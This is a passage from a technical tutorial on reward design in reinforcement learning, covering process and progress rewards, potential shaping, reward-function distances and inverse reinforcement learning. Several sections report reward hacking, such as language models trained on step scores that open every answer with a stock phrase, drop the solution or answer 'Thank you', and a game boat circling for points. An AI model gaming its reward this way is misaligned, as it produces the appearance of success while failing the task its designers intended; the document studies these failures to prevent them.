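Shao and colleagues used their step scores as rewards in PPO, giving one at the end of each step. Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8% using an outcome reward model. On the harder MATH problems, accuracy rose from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% using the outcome model. Using value estimates as rewards therefore did no obvious harm here, though the gain over the outcome model was modest.

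### Rewarding progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that a step's score should be its advantage, which is how much the step changes the chance of success. Suppose one step lowers the chance from 0.60 to 0.55, while another raises it from 0.30 to 0.50. The first step has the higher Q-value, despite lowering the chance, because Q also reflects the good position that earlier steps had reached. The advantages are −0.05 and +0.20, so the second step ranks higher by advantage.

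They measure progress under a separate policy, the "prover", instead of the model being trained (the base policy). A policy-gradient algorithm already uses the base policy's own advantages, so adding them as a reward doesn't change the direction of the expected update. The results of Manvi and colleagues are consistent with this, because their better critic made the estimates of those advantages less noisy.

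The prover must be neither too weak nor too strong. A prover that never succeeds gives every step an advantage of 0, and so does one that always succeeds. Setlur and colleagues build provers of different strengths by letting the base policy make K attempts and choosing the best, so a prover's chance of success is the base policy's Pass@K. Take two steps after which a single attempt succeeds with probability 0.2 and 0.4:

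| Attempts (K) | After the worse step | After the better step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| 32 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.001 |

In their experiments on searching for solutions with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, K = 4 worked best.

The reinforcement learning experiments used Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, trained on mathematics problems. The reward was the usual outcome reward, based on the final answer, plus the prover's advantage, with a weight of 5 for the smaller model and 3 for the larger. Accuracy rose by 11% and 15% over the starting models, in both cases over 7% more than with the outcome reward alone. The smaller model reached the accuracy of outcome-only training about six times faster. A 2-billion-parameter prover was the best choice even for the larger model, so the benefit didn't come from imitating a stronger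 teacher.

They also tried the prover's Q in place of its advantage. The model then learned to begin every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". A capable prover can often solve a problem after such a step, so the step has a positive Q, but the prover was just as likely to solve the problem before it. The model never dropped this habit or found a better solution. When asked how many four-person committees a club of 25 can form, it set up the right formula but answered 104,005 instead of 12,650.

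In theory, Q and the advantage should lead to the same update if the algorithm uses every possible action in a state, because they differ by the same amount for all of those actions. Real training uses only a few sampled steps, so a step with a positive Q becomes more likely even if it achieved nothing. This is why the choice between Q and the advantage mattered in practice.

*Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also rewards progress, but in simulated robot tasks. A language model divides the task into subtasks and writes a program Φ that measures how far the robot has got. The reward is γΦ(next state) − Φ(state), plus a bonus for success. The difference term is potential shaping, so adding it leaves the best policies unchanged. On two long tasks, lifting a peg upright and picking an object out of a hole, the robots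 succeeded almost every time, while the comparison methods succeeded less than 15% of the time.

### What happens when step scores are added up

A value already includes the reward expected later, so a designer who gives it as a reward at every step counts the same future reward repeatedly. Suppose the corridor robot receives V* for each cell it enters, which is 9 for cell 3 and 10 for cell 4, and still receives the usual 10 for cell 5. Going straight to the exit now returns 9 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.81 × 10 = 26.1. Shuttling between cells 3 and 4 forever returns about 94.7, so the best policy is to stay near the exit without taking it.

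Correctness scores can cause a similar problem. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a process reward model on PRM800K, a dataset in which people judged the correctness of each step, so their model is not a value function in the way that *Math-Shepherd*'s is. They used its scores as rewards to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 mathematics problems, and compared two ways of combining the scores.

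With the usual sum of future rewards, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five benchmarks was around 30%, down from 39.5% before this training. The process reward model gave higher scores to steps that planned or discussed the solution than to faulty calculations, so the language model learned to write the planning and leave out the solution.

Cheng and colleagues instead define the return at each step, up to and including the worst one, as the lowest score among the remaining steps. After the worst step, the return is 0. Extra good steps can't raise the minimum, so padding an answer with them doesn't increase the return. Cheng and colleagues had noticed that people who use process reward models to choose among finished solutions already judge each solution by its worst step.

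| Training signal | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.5% |
| Checked final answers only | 48.3% |
| Step scores, minimum | 49.3% |
| Step scores, minimum, plus checked answers for 10% of problems | 53.3% |

These figures come from the best saved version of each model. On one of the benchmarks, the methods with step scores needed about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy as methods that used checked answers alone.

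Taking the minimum of the step scores means the objective is no longer their expected sum. Ordinary rewards could express this objective only if the state also recorded the lowest score so far.

*Math-Shepherd* also gave a reward after each step, and its models improved. The experiments differ in too many ways to show why. For example, Shao and colleagues penalized divergence from the reference model 40 times as heavily as Cheng and colleagues did, and allowed at most 512 tokens rather than 8,192.

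Using the minimum delayed the exploitation of the step scores but didn't prevent it. When trained on step scores alone, the model began giving empty or irrelevant responses, such as "Thank you," at around training step 270. The process reward model rated these highly because it scores each step without using the steps after it, so the lack of a solution later in the response didn't lower the score. Checking the final answers for a tenth of the problems kept training stable.

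## When two different reward functions set the same task

Other rewards besides the corridor's 10, 1 and 0 would also send the robot right. Some changes to a reward function alter almost every number in it without changing the best policy, while others look harmless but change the best policy to one that fails at the task. A designer needs to distinguish these two kinds of change before adding hints for a learner, or when checking whether a learned reward function matches the intended one.

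### Scaling and constant shifts

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which policy is best if the objective is expected return alone, because it multiplies every policy's expected return by that number. If the objective also includes an entropy bonus or a KL penalty, doubling the rewards has the same effect on the best policy as halving the weight of that term.

Adding a constant to every reward is riskier because it can change the best policy. Adding 2 to every corridor reward made shuttling forever, with a return of 20, better than finishing, and any constant above about 1.11 does the same. A negative constant can also change the best policy, because it penalizes every extra step. Subtracting more than about 4.15 from each step's reward makes it best for the robot to leave at once through cell 1.

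The constant matters because the robot receives it at every step and controls how many steps it takes. In a process that never ends, every policy receives the constant forever, so an extra 2 per step raises every return by 20. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, assume such a process when they count constant shifts as harmless. In the corridor, the last step would have to make up for the constants the robot misses by finishing early. If that step earned an extra 20 instead of an extra 2, the direct route right would return 8.1 + 2 + 1.8 + 16.2 = 28.1, which is again 8.1 more than shuttling.

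### The potential-shaping theorem

That compensated constant is a special case of potential shaping. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell made the method well known in 1999, although *Reward Shaping* (2025), a set of course notes, traces a similar result to Porteus in 1975. The designer chooses a potential Φ, which assigns a number to each state and 0 to terminal states, and adds this term to the reward for every transition:

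F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem says that the best policies stay the same. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, give the short proof, which adds up the discounted terms along a trajectory:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does γ²Φ(s₂), and so on. After T steps only the two ends remain:

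γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the trajectory has reached a terminal state, the first part is 0. If it never ends, the first part shrinks towards 0, provided that γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. The return of every trajectory therefore changes by −Φ(s₀), which the agent can't influence:

J′(π) = J(π) − E[Φ(s₀)]

This also proves that all policies keep their order and the gaps between them, which is more than the theorem claims. The proof does not use the dynamics, so the result holds for any dynamics. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues, 2022) proves the same theorem for objectives with an entropy term.

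Potential shaping can fix the bonus of 3 for entering cell 4, which made the robot shuttle forever. If cell 4 has a potential of 10/3 and every other cell has 0, entering cell 4 still adds 0.9 × 10/3 = 3 to the reward, but leaving it now subtracts 10/3. A lap from cell 3 to cell 4 and back therefore adds 3 − 0.9 × 10/3 = 0 to the return, and the direct route returns 2.7 + 0.81 × (10 − 10/3) = 8.1, the same as without the bonus.

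Φ must be 0 at terminal states. If cell 1 had a potential of 10 and all other cells had a potential of 0, stepping left from cell 2 would return 1 + 9 = 10, and the robot would take the wrong exit.

### Why no other bonus is safe in every environment

To never change the best policies, whatever the rewards and dynamics, a bonus F must add the same amount to the return of every infinite trajectory from a given state s. Suppose instead that F adds 5 to the return of one trajectory from s and 3 to the return of another. In some environment, the agent can choose between the two, and the original rewards favour the second by 1. The bonus then puts the first ahead by 1 and reverses the agent's choice.

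Call this total −Φ(s). A trajectory that starts by moving from s to s′ collects F(s, a, s′) and then, one step later, the total for s′:

−Φ(s) = F(s, a, s′) − γΦ(s′)

Rearranging gives F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), so the bonus is potential shaping after all.

Ng, Harada and Russell's version of this converse assumed that any state might follow any other. Jenner and colleagues assume only that, where two next states are possible, the agent might be able to choose between them. Their result therefore still applies if the designer knows that the environment is a grid but not where the walls are.

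A designer who knows the dynamics exactly has more freedom to change the reward. Raising the reward for cell 1 from 1 to 7 is not potential shaping, but going right is still best, since 8.1 is more than 7. If the floor were slippery, so that each move right succeeded only half the time and otherwise left the robot where it was, going right from cell 2 would be worth about 6.09, and the robot would go left. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the changes that preserve the best policies in a given task.

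Even in the original corridor, raising the reward for cell 1 to 7 changes the ranking of worse policies. Tossing a coin in every cell used to beat going left, by 2.37 to 1, and now loses by 6.39 to 7. Keeping the whole ranking is a stricter requirement. For fixed dynamics, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, state that two reward functions rank all policies alike if and only if three operations turn one into the other: positive scaling, potential shaping, and moving reward between an action's possible next states without changing its average. (These freedoms also limit what an observer can infer from behaviour, a problem that Skalse and Abate (2024) analyse in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.)

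### Shaping that turns reward into advantage

Shaping changes the return from any state s onward by −Φ(s). The value functions become V − Φ and Q − Φ, so the advantage, Q − V, doesn't change.

If the designer chooses Φ = V*, the new V* is 0 in every state. The shaped reward, averaged over the possible next states, becomes

E[R(s, a, s′) + γV*(s′)] − V*(s) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s) = A*(s, a)

In the corridor each action has only one outcome, so the shaped reward equals the advantage on every step.

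| Cell and move | Original reward | γV*(next cell) | V*(cell) | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, left | 1 | 0 | 8.1 | −7.1 |
| 2, right | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 0 |
| 3, left | 0 | 7.29 | 9 | −1.71 |
| 3, right | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 4, left | 0 | 8.1 | 10 | −1.9 |
| 4, right | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

A robot with these rewards doesn't need to plan ahead, because the best action in each cell is the one with the highest immediate reward. This is why it matters whether a reward model has learned rewards or advantages. The robot loitered near the exit when its reward for entering each cell was V* itself. The shaped rewards avoid this problem because the robot gains reward only when its prospects improve and loses reward when they get worse.

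When outcomes are random, only the average reward equals the advantage. On the slippery floor, where a move right from cell 4 succeeds 80% of the time, V* at cell 4 is about 9.76. A successful move earns 0.24 and a slip earns −0.98. Weighted by their probabilities, these average to 0, which is the advantage of moving right.

A designer who knows V* has already solved the problem, so in practice Φ is a guess at V*. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the 1999 paper, gives an example for a grid where each step has a reward of −1 and a move succeeds 80% of the time. The guess is minus the number of steps to the goal, divided by 0.8. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that a learner with shaped rewards makes the same updates as a learner with unshaped rewards whose initial Q estimates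 are higher by Φ. Potential shaping therefore amounts to giving the learner a first guess, which experience can correct.

### Bonuses that pay for going in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated bicycle to balance and ride to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they report that it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, though retellings often place the circles around the goal. The bicycle gained reward on every lap. A potential based on distance would have penalised it for the half of the lap spent moving away from the goal.

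Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) tested the same mistake under controlled conditions in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*. Their agent had to cross a 9 × 9 grid through a gap in a wall or in a line of lava, and saw only the cells near it. One bonus rewarded each reduction in straight-line distance to the goal but did not penalize increases. The agent could then get a return of about 2.0 by stepping back and forth between two neighbouring cells, comparable to the return for reaching the goal. It learned the task in none of 20 runs with this bonus, but in 17 of 20 when the same distances were used as a potential.

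The best-known case of circling is a boat in the racing game CoastRunners, which OpenAI described in 2016. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the boat learned to circle and hit the same few targets each time they reappeared, without finishing the race. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) lists it beside the bicycle as an example of a hacked shaping reward. But the bicycle's designers added a bad bonus to a task they had specified correctly, whereas the boat's points were its only reward. Adding a potential-based bonus to those points would have left circling as good as before, because such a bonus preserves the task the original reward sets, even if that task is wrong.

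### The same best policy, but different learning

The theorem covers which policies are best, but not how fast or how safely an agent finds them. Khabibullaev and Dandekar found that in the lava task, when the agent had the wider of two fields of view, a potential based on the shortest path around obstacles raised the final success rate from 76% to 93%. A potential based on straight-line distance, which ignores obstacles, gave no clear benefit.

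Shaping also made the agent enter lava more often early in training. The potentials rose from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, and had to be 0 in lava too, because lava ends the episode. Halfway along, stepping into lava therefore earned a shaping reward of about 0.5 with the straight-line potential, while the best ordinary step earned about 0.12. Over a whole episode, the shaping rewards add up to the same discounted total whether the agent dies or succeeds, so dying is never the best policy, but the agent has to learn this. During the first 500,000 steps, 53% of episodes ended in lava with the straight-line potential, compared with 23% without shaping.

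In the task with a plain wall and the narrower view, 3 of 10 runs with the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops and never learned the task, while all 10 runs without shaping learned it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the potential, being negative, gave the agent a small reward for standing still. They added 1 to it in all non-terminal states, which turned that reward into a penalty, but 2 of 10 runs still failed, and the cause remains unknown.

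### Measuring how far apart two reward functions are

Researchers usually test a learned reward function by training a policy on it and watching how the policy behaves. Gleave and colleagues point out that a good reward function looks bad in this test if training fails, and that a bad one can still look good. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B last. The agent correctly goes to A, but if the way to A is blocked, it goes to C instead of B.

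Comparing the reward values directly is no better. Over the corridor's six moves, the ordinary (Euclidean) distance from the original rewards is 13.1 to the shaped rewards in the table, which set the same task, but only 6 to the version that pays 7 for cell 1, which ranks policies differently.

Gleave and colleagues designed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that ignores shaping and scale. It first replaces each reward function with a standard form:

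C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters are states and actions drawn independently at random. If someone has added a potential, Φ(s) lowers the first term and raises the third by the same amount. Φ(s′) cancels in a similar way, and the last term removes what is left. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen sample of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which ranges from 0 to 1.

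A small EPIC distance between two reward functions limits the regret, which is the return an agent loses, as measured by one function, when it follows the best policy for the other. The regret is at most the distance times the size of the reward function times 16K/(1 − γ). K is small if the sample covers the transitions that the two best policies make, and large if it underrepresents some of them. Even with K = 1 and γ = 0.9, the factor is 160, so the bound is useful only when the distance is tiny. But it also applies to untested environments, as long as the sample includes their transitions.

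To achieve this, EPIC evaluates rewards on transitions that may be impossible, such as a jump from cell 2 to cell 5. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that a learned reward function is inaccurate on transitions unlike its training data, and proposes DARD, a version that takes the dynamics into account.

Skalse and colleagues go further in this direction with a family of distances called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), which are specific to one environment. One member of the family replaces each reward with

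E[R(s, a, S′) + γV^π(S′)] − V^π(s)

for some fixed policy π. This is the advantage function of π, so the method compares two reward functions by the advantages they imply. It then scales both to the same size and measures the distance between them. With "right everywhere" as π, the corridor's original and shaped rewards are at distance 0, and the version that pays 7 for cell 1 is at distance 0.80, on a scale that ends at 2 for opposite rewards.

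A STARC distance is 0 exactly when two reward functions rank all policies alike. It also gives upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret, measured as a share of the difference between the best and worst possible returns. If the distance is small, switching policies without lowering the return under the second reward function can't lose much return under the first, whereas some such switch loses a lot if the distance is large. EPIC has no such lower bound, and it can be positive for reward functions that rank all policies alike. Gleave and colleagues had already noted that no distance can give a lower bound for every environment, since in some environments the agent's actions make no difference. STARC avoids this problem by fixing the dynamics, so researchers must recompute the distance when the dynamics change.

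On 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD and 0.86 for the advantage-based STARC distance. Estimates of distance are much less accurate in large environments. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between a reward function and a shaped copy of itself, although the true distance is 0. Their estimates were 1.26 for a reward with a second, false target and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the true reward. The three estimates are in the right order, but a researcher couldn't use an estimate of 0.90 to judge whether a learned reward function is safe to optimise.

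## Inverse reinforcement learning: inferring a reward function from behaviour

Suppose an observer sees the corridor robot go right from cells 2, 3 and 4 but doesn't know its rewards. Given the dynamics, a discount factor and demonstrations like this one, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function under which the behaviour is good. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes this as modelling another agent's preferences from its behaviour, so nobody has to write the reward function by hand. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) recommends IRL for tasks such as walking and driving, which people do easily but find hard to score.

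### Why infer a reward instead of copying the behaviour?

Behavioural cloning, an alternative to inverse reinforcement learning, trains a policy by supervised learning to predict the expert's action in each state. It doesn't need rewards or a model of the environment's dynamics. Its weakness is that small errors compound, as *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) explains. A policy with a 1% chance of error at each step has about a 37% chance of finishing a 100-step task without a mistake, and its first mistake may take it to a state that no demonstration covers.

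A copied policy also doesn't specify the goal of the actions. A robot that has copied "go right" is stuck at the locked door to cell 5, while one with the correct reward function can replan. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, whose 2000 paper gave IRL its standard form, described the reward function as the most "succinct, robust, and transferable" definition of a task (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*).

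### Linear constraints and the zero reward

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell first characterise all the reward functions for which a given policy π is optimal. In every state, no action may have a higher Q than the one π takes:

Q^π(s, π(s)) ≥ Q^π(s, a) for every s and a

With the policy and the dynamics fixed, Q^π is a weighted sum of the rewards, so these are linear inequalities in the unknown rewards. Oh's university slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive them for rewards of the form R(s). The reward for the current state is then the same on both sides and cancels, leaving a comparison between the values of the possible next states.

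In the corridor, let x be the reward for entering cell 1 and y the reward for entering cell 5, with 0 for every other step. Going right everywhere is optimal exactly when y ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0.81y. The true rewards, x = 1 and y = 10, meet these conditions, but so do x = 8 and y = 10, or x = −5 and y = 0. Setting both x and y to 0 also meets them, and fits any other behaviour too, because every policy is optimal when all rewards are zero.

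Ng and Russell exclude it by choosing the reward function that best separates the observed policy from the alternatives. They measure this separation by adding up, over all states, the difference in Q between the observed action and the next-best one. In the corridor this sum is 1.171y − x, which has no maximum unless the rewards are limited. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe adding a bound on the rewards and a penalty λ on their total size, which favours reward functions with few non-zero entries. Linear programming then finds the reward function efficiently.

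With rewards limited to between −10 and 10 and no penalty, the solution is x = −10 and y = 10. With a penalty weight of λ = 1.1, the solution is x = 0 and y = 10. When λ is above 1.171, the solution is again the zero reward.

The first two answers both send the robot right, but they lead to different behaviour behind a locked door. With x = 0 the robot has no reason to leave, and with x = −10 it has a reason to stay away from cell 1, whereas the true reward sends it there. Demonstrations of going right put only an upper limit on x, so the rest of the answer comes from the rule for breaking ties. (How much behaviour leaves open in general is a question of its own.)

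### Matching feature expectations

A separate reward for every state is hopeless in a task like driving. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, published in 2004, Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a). A driving feature might be 1 during a collision and 0 otherwise. The expected return is then a weighted sum too:

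J(π) = θ · μ(π), where μ(π) = E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …]

The vector μ(π) contains the policy's feature expectations, which are the expected discounted sums of each feature. If a learner's feature expectations equal the expert's, the two have the same expected return for every θ, so matching the expert's return doesn't require knowing θ.

If the corridor's two features are "enters cell 1" and "enters cell 5", the demonstration has feature expectations of 0 and 0.81. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm works towards such a target in rounds:

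1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find weights, of limited size, for which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the largest possible margin.
3. Compute the best policy for those weights and add it to the list.
4. Stop when the margin is small. Some mixture of the listed policies then nearly matches the expert.

Abbeel and Ng show that this takes few rounds and yields a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert under the expert's own reward. The algorithm uses the weights only to produce a policy, and may never find the expert's reward.

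### Bayesian IRL

Bayesian IRL infers a probability distribution over reward functions instead of choosing one. It starts with a prior over reward functions and a model of how the demonstrator acts. The model typically assumes that the demonstrator chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(αQ*(s, a)), where a larger α means the demonstrator picks the best action more reliably. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the likelihood of the observed actions to give a posterior over reward functions.

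Suppose three candidate reward functions for the corridor have equal prior probabilities: the true rewards, the true rewards with the exits swapped, and zero. With α = 1, the probability of going right three times is 0.74 under the true rewards, 0.125 under the zero reward and about 0.00002 under the swapped ones. One demonstration raises the probability of the true rewards to 85%, and a second identical one raises it to 97%. The zero reward becomes less probable because it implies that the robot chooses its direction at random in every cell, and random choices are unlikely to be so consistent.

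The method shows how uncertain its estimates are, which would have warned a designer about the reward for cell 1. But it must solve the MDP for every candidate reward function. Gleave and Toyer wrote in 2022 that researchers had demonstrated it only in relatively simple environments.

### Maximum-entropy IRL and the soft Bellman equation

Many policies can match the same feature expectations. Brian Ziebart's maximum-entropy IRL, which became the most popular form, chooses the most random one, on the principle of assuming nothing that the data don't require. Gleave and Toyer derive the reward weights θ from this choice as the multipliers that enforce the matching constraints, one for each feature.

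The resulting policy is the best one for a demonstrator who maximises return plus an entropy bonus with weight 1. Its value functions satisfy the soft Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

A "soft maximum" replaces the maximum used in the ordinary equation for V*. It lies between the largest Q and that Q plus the logarithm of the number of actions. The policy depends on the soft advantage, Q − V, so actions with nearly equal Q-values get nearly equal probabilities, and clearly worse actions are rare but still possible. The method can therefore treat a demonstrator's occasional mistakes as chance, but it will misinterpret systematic ones.

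Learning means choosing θ to make the demonstrations as probable as possible. Each demonstrated action contributes Q(s, a) − V(s), discounted by γᵗ, to the log-likelihood. For rewards that are linear in the features, and with enough demonstrations to represent the dynamics, the gradient is simple:

gradient = demonstrated feature expectations − feature expectations of the current soft policy

If the demonstrator enters cell 5 more often than the model predicts, the reward for cell 5 goes up. When a neural network computes the reward, the gradient of the reward with respect to the network's parameters replaces the features.

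Ziebart's first version gave each trajectory a probability proportional to exp(return) multiplied by the probabilities of its transitions. In a deterministic environment, this is equivalent to the later version, maximum causal entropy. In a random one, it models the agent as if it could choose the outcomes of random transitions. Gleave and Toyer give the example of a shortcut that leads to a reward of 1 half the time and −100 otherwise. For a small enough discount factor, the model predicts that the agent will prefer the shortcut to a safe path. Maximum causal entropy avoids this by using the equations above.

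### One update in the corridor

Both weights start at 0. The entropy bonus stops when the episode ends, so the soft policy avoids the exits. Solving the soft Bellman equation gives V ≈ 3.45 in cells 2 and 4 and V ≈ 3.80 in cell 3. From a cell next to an exit, the robot takes that exit only 3% of the time.

This policy's feature expectations from cell 2 are 0.089 for entering cell 1 and 0.058 for entering cell 5. The demonstration's are 0 and 0.81, so the gradient is (−0.089, 0.752). A step of size 10 gives the following.

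| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for cell 1 | 0 | −0.89 |
| Reward for cell 5 | 0 | 7.52 |
| Probability of right in cell 2 | 0.968 | 0.999 |
| Probability of right in cell 3 | 0.500 | 0.753 |
| Probability of right in cell 4 | 0.032 | 0.710 |
| Probability of the whole demonstration | 0.015 | 0.53 |

The new policy's expectation for cell 5 is 0.69, still below 0.81, so the next update raises that cell's reward again. With this single perfect demonstration, the updates never converge, because a soft policy always has some chance of turning back and its expectation approaches 0.81 only as the reward grows without limit. In practice, someone has to limit the weights or stop early. If the demonstrations came from a robot that followed the soft policy for rewards of 1 and 10, the updates would recover those rewards. But such a robot leaves through cell 1 only about once in 1,300 runs,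 so learning the reward for cell 1 would take thousands of demonstrations.

An incentive to prolong or shorten episodes can distort real experiments. Gleave and Toyer warn that many implementations implicitly use a reward of 0 after an episode ends. Some network designs also force all learned rewards to be positive, which teaches the agent to stay alive, or all to be negative, which teaches it to finish quickly, regardless of the demonstrations. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, a constant positive reward until the robot falls is enough to produce behaviour that looks competent.

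### The same model in economics

Economists were solving this problem before it was called IRL. In 1987 John Rust used a dynamic discrete choice model to study when a manager replaces bus engines. Similar replacement problems had led Bellman to the MDP thirty years earlier. In these models, the agent's reward for each action is r(s, a) plus a random shock, and the agent always takes the best action given the shocks. The analyst sees the agent's choices but not the shocks.

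Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that this model is equivalent to the maximum-entropy model if the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail) with mean zero and unit scale. The choice probabilities and values then satisfy the soft Bellman equation exactly. Economists attribute the variation in the manager's choices to reasons nobody recorded, while IRL researchers attribute it to the manager randomising. No amount of data on states and actions can distinguish these explanations.

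Rust's algorithm also has the same structure as maximum-entropy IRL. An outer loop adjusts the reward parameters to raise the likelihood, and an inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation for each setting. The inner loop becomes very slow as state variables are added. With six variables and ten grid points for each, it must update a million states. In 1993 Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a shortcut that uses the observed frequencies of actions. Since π = exp(Q − V), the difference in Q between two actions in the same state is the difference in the logarithms of their frequencies. If a robot in cell 4 goes right 83% of the time and left 17% of the time, its Q for right is higher by log(0.83/0.17) ≈ 1.6. To get from such differences to rewards, economists fix the reward of one "anchor" action in each state. For the buses this is replacing the engine, whose cost is part of the model.

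### Adversarial IRL

Maximum-entropy IRL requires knowing the dynamics and solving the soft Bellman equation completely after every change to θ. Adversarial methods require neither and instead train a policy by reinforcement learning alongside a discriminator, a classifier trained to distinguish the expert's steps from the policy's. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a perfectly trained discriminator outputs a probability of 0.5 everywhere by the end of training, so only the policy is useful afterwards.

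Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build the discriminator so that it contains something like a reward:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a | s))

The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s, a) − log π(a | s), a learned reward plus an entropy bonus. When the policy matches the expert, D = 0.5 everywhere and f = log π. By the soft Bellman equation, log π is the soft advantage. So although the method is meant to learn a reward, f is an advantage function and contains no more information than the expert's action probabilities.

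An advantage depends on the dynamics of the place where the expert was trained. To separate the two, Fu and colleagues write f as a reward plus potential shaping:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Under suitable conditions, g becomes the true reward and h becomes the soft V*, each up to a constant. This version recovered the true reward in random MDPs with 16 states. When Fu and colleagues then changed the dynamics, optimizing the recovered reward still produced the optimal policy, while optimizing a reward that could depend on the action produced a policy only slightly better than random.

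They also trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to run, then disabled and shrank two of its legs. Retrained with the inferred state-only reward, the ant learned to crawl on its hind legs and scored 130. Retraining with the true reward scored 316, while the policy copied by GAIL scored −59, so the inferred reward was still useful after the change but far from perfect. When neither the body nor the environment changed, inferring a reward brought no clear benefit, since GAIL and the unrestricted version of adversarial IRL did about equally well on four standard tasks. The state-only restriction lowered the score on one of those tasks from 1,840 to 892.

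Kang shows that recovering g depends on four conditions. The true reward must depend only on the state, the dynamics must be deterministic, and training must reach its exact optimum. Every pair of states must also be linked by a chain in which the agent can reach any two consecutive states in one step from the same place. Even the corridor fails this last condition, because each move switches between odd and even cells, so no chain links an odd cell to an even one. Adding 1 for every step out of cells 2 and 4 and subtracting 0.9 for every step out of cell 3 raises the return of every route from cell 2 by 1, so no demonstration could reveal the change.

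### Learning Q first and reading off the reward

Adversarial training is often unstable because two networks chase each other. Garg and colleagues avoid this by learning a single function, Q. The soft Bellman equation turns Q into a policy, and the same equation, rearranged, turns it into a reward:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)], where V(s′) = log Σ exp Q(s′, a′)

For the robot with an entropy bonus and the original corridor rewards, the soft Q for going left from cell 4 is 8.42 and the soft V of cell 3 is 9.35. The reward for that move is 8.42 − 0.9 × 9.35 ≈ 0, which matches the original reward. Going right has a Q of 10 and leads to a terminal state, so its reward is 10.

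Every Q therefore has a corresponding reward function for which it is correct. This lets Garg and colleagues search over Q alone, and the search has a single optimum when Q is a table of values. Their method, IQ-Learn, could imitate an expert from one demonstration without interacting further with the environment. On Atari games, it scored three to seven times as high as earlier methods. The rewards it recovered correlated strongly with the true ones.

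That correlation is partly due to the regulariser, which penalises large rewards. Kang points out that adding the same number to the Q-values of all actions in a state changes the reward only by potential shaping and leaves the rest of the objective unchanged. Among these versions of the reward, the penalty favours those with smaller values, whether or not they are closer to the true reward.

The methods therefore differ in which function they learn and which one the user receives.

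| Method | Represented | Computed on the way | Handed over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Policy | Nothing else | Policy |
| Ng and Russell | Reward | Q of the observed policy | Reward |
| Abbeel and Ng | Reward weights | Best policies and their feature expectations | Policy |
| Bayesian IRL | Distribution over rewards | Q* for each candidate | Distribution over rewards |
| Maximum entropy | Reward | Soft Q and V, feature expectations | Reward and policy |
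| GAIL | Policy and discriminator | Estimates of return | Policy |
| Adversarial IRL | Policy, reward and shaping term | Soft advantage | Reward and policy |
| IQ-Learn | Soft Q | Soft V | Policy, and a reward read off Q |

### How many demonstrations are enough?

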